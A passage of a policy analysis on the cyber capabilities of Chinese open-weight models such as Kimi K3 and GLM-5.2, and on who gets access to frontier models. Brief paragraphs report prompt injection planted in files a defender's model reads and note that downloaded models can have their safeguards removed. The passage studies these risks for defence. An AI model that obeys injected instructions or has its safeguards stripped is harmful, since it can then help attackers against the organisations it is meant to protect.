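A joint test in July suggests they had not done so by then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.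 Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so it could probably threaten a small, badly defended organisation.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open-weight models had made the dispute over access pointless. Kimi K3's results a month later showed that this was premature for the hardest work, but it is closer to the truth for ordinary defensive work. A ministry that has never scanned its own code would probably find plenty to fix using a model six months behind the best.

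Downloadable models also let users avoid sending code to an outside company, a requirement that troubled the Japanese banks and ENISA. They are cheap to run on somebody else's hardware, too. On that basis, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself on expensive data-centre chips, which a small cyber agency is unlikely to have.

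An attacker may also hide instructions in the files a defender's model reads. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack of this kind in CAISI's tests, though the American models held out longer against attacks tailored to each model.

Attackers get the same benefits. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused an ExploitBench task. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, took some account of this in August. It had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing it for download, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was in effect a very short vetted-access programme, run from China. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that downloadable models with such cyber skills would greatly accelerate the threat.

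### Cooperation among middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some international influence but much less than the United States or China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers worried about their cybersecurity are stronger if they work together. Bailey made a similar point about banks in May, saying the spillovers are so large that "we can't just have a single sort of national approach".

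Britain and Canada already exchange information about advanced models, and the EU is considering buying access to them jointly. Renzullo and Hall want Germany to extend its cyber-diplomacy projects to Bolivia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras while those countries are still building their defences. Their proposal addresses the shortage of skilled people, which access to a model would not solve.

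Acting together is less likely to get countries into an American programme sooner. ENISA, which serves 27 countries, waited until September to use Mythos, while South Korea negotiated alone and its cyber agency was admitted by early June. A larger group can bargain harder, but it must satisfy more members before it can sign anything, and the US government can still object.

Pooling resources would help more with models that countries can download and run without anyone's permission. Several countries could share the chips to run such a model and a team of engineers to check its findings. But each country would have to trust its partners with knowledge of flaws it had not yet repaired. They could begin with open-source programs they all use, since the code is already public and a repair helps every member.

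### Where exclusion is justified

Anthropic's argument for barring Chinese companies is that the law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their managers and staff would prefer. The companies could also use Claude's answers to train rival models.

China's disclosure rules strengthen this argument. If Huawei used Mythos on its own products and found a flaw in their Linux code, it might have to tell the ministry within two days. The Chinese government could then know of a flaw in computers worldwide weeks before anyone had repaired it. Anthropic now encourages Glasswing members to share their findings with each other, but the same rules would make this hard for Huawei.

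A rule based on ownership is blunt because it excludes a Chinese hospital along with a military supplier. But Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which Chinese customers the state will approach, so a case-by-case test would probably be worse. China lags by about half a year, so the ban will not keep capable models from Beijing for long, but it can still give Glasswing's members those months to make their repairs.

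This ban also does less harm to the world if outsiders use other tools to look for flaws in Chinese products. Independent researchers were already doing more of this, and were credited with finding about 142 flaws a month after the launch, up from 113 before it. China's rules allow foreigners to report a flaw to the vendor.

None of this justifies leaving out a Bolivian ministry, which has no comparable duty to a hostile state. A narrower security argument against giving the ministry the model directly is that criminals could steal a badly protected agency's account or its list of unrepaired flaws. But a vetted security firm could run the model for the ministry, as OpenAI's partners already do for their customers, if somebody paid the firm and the ministry had engineers to install the repairs.
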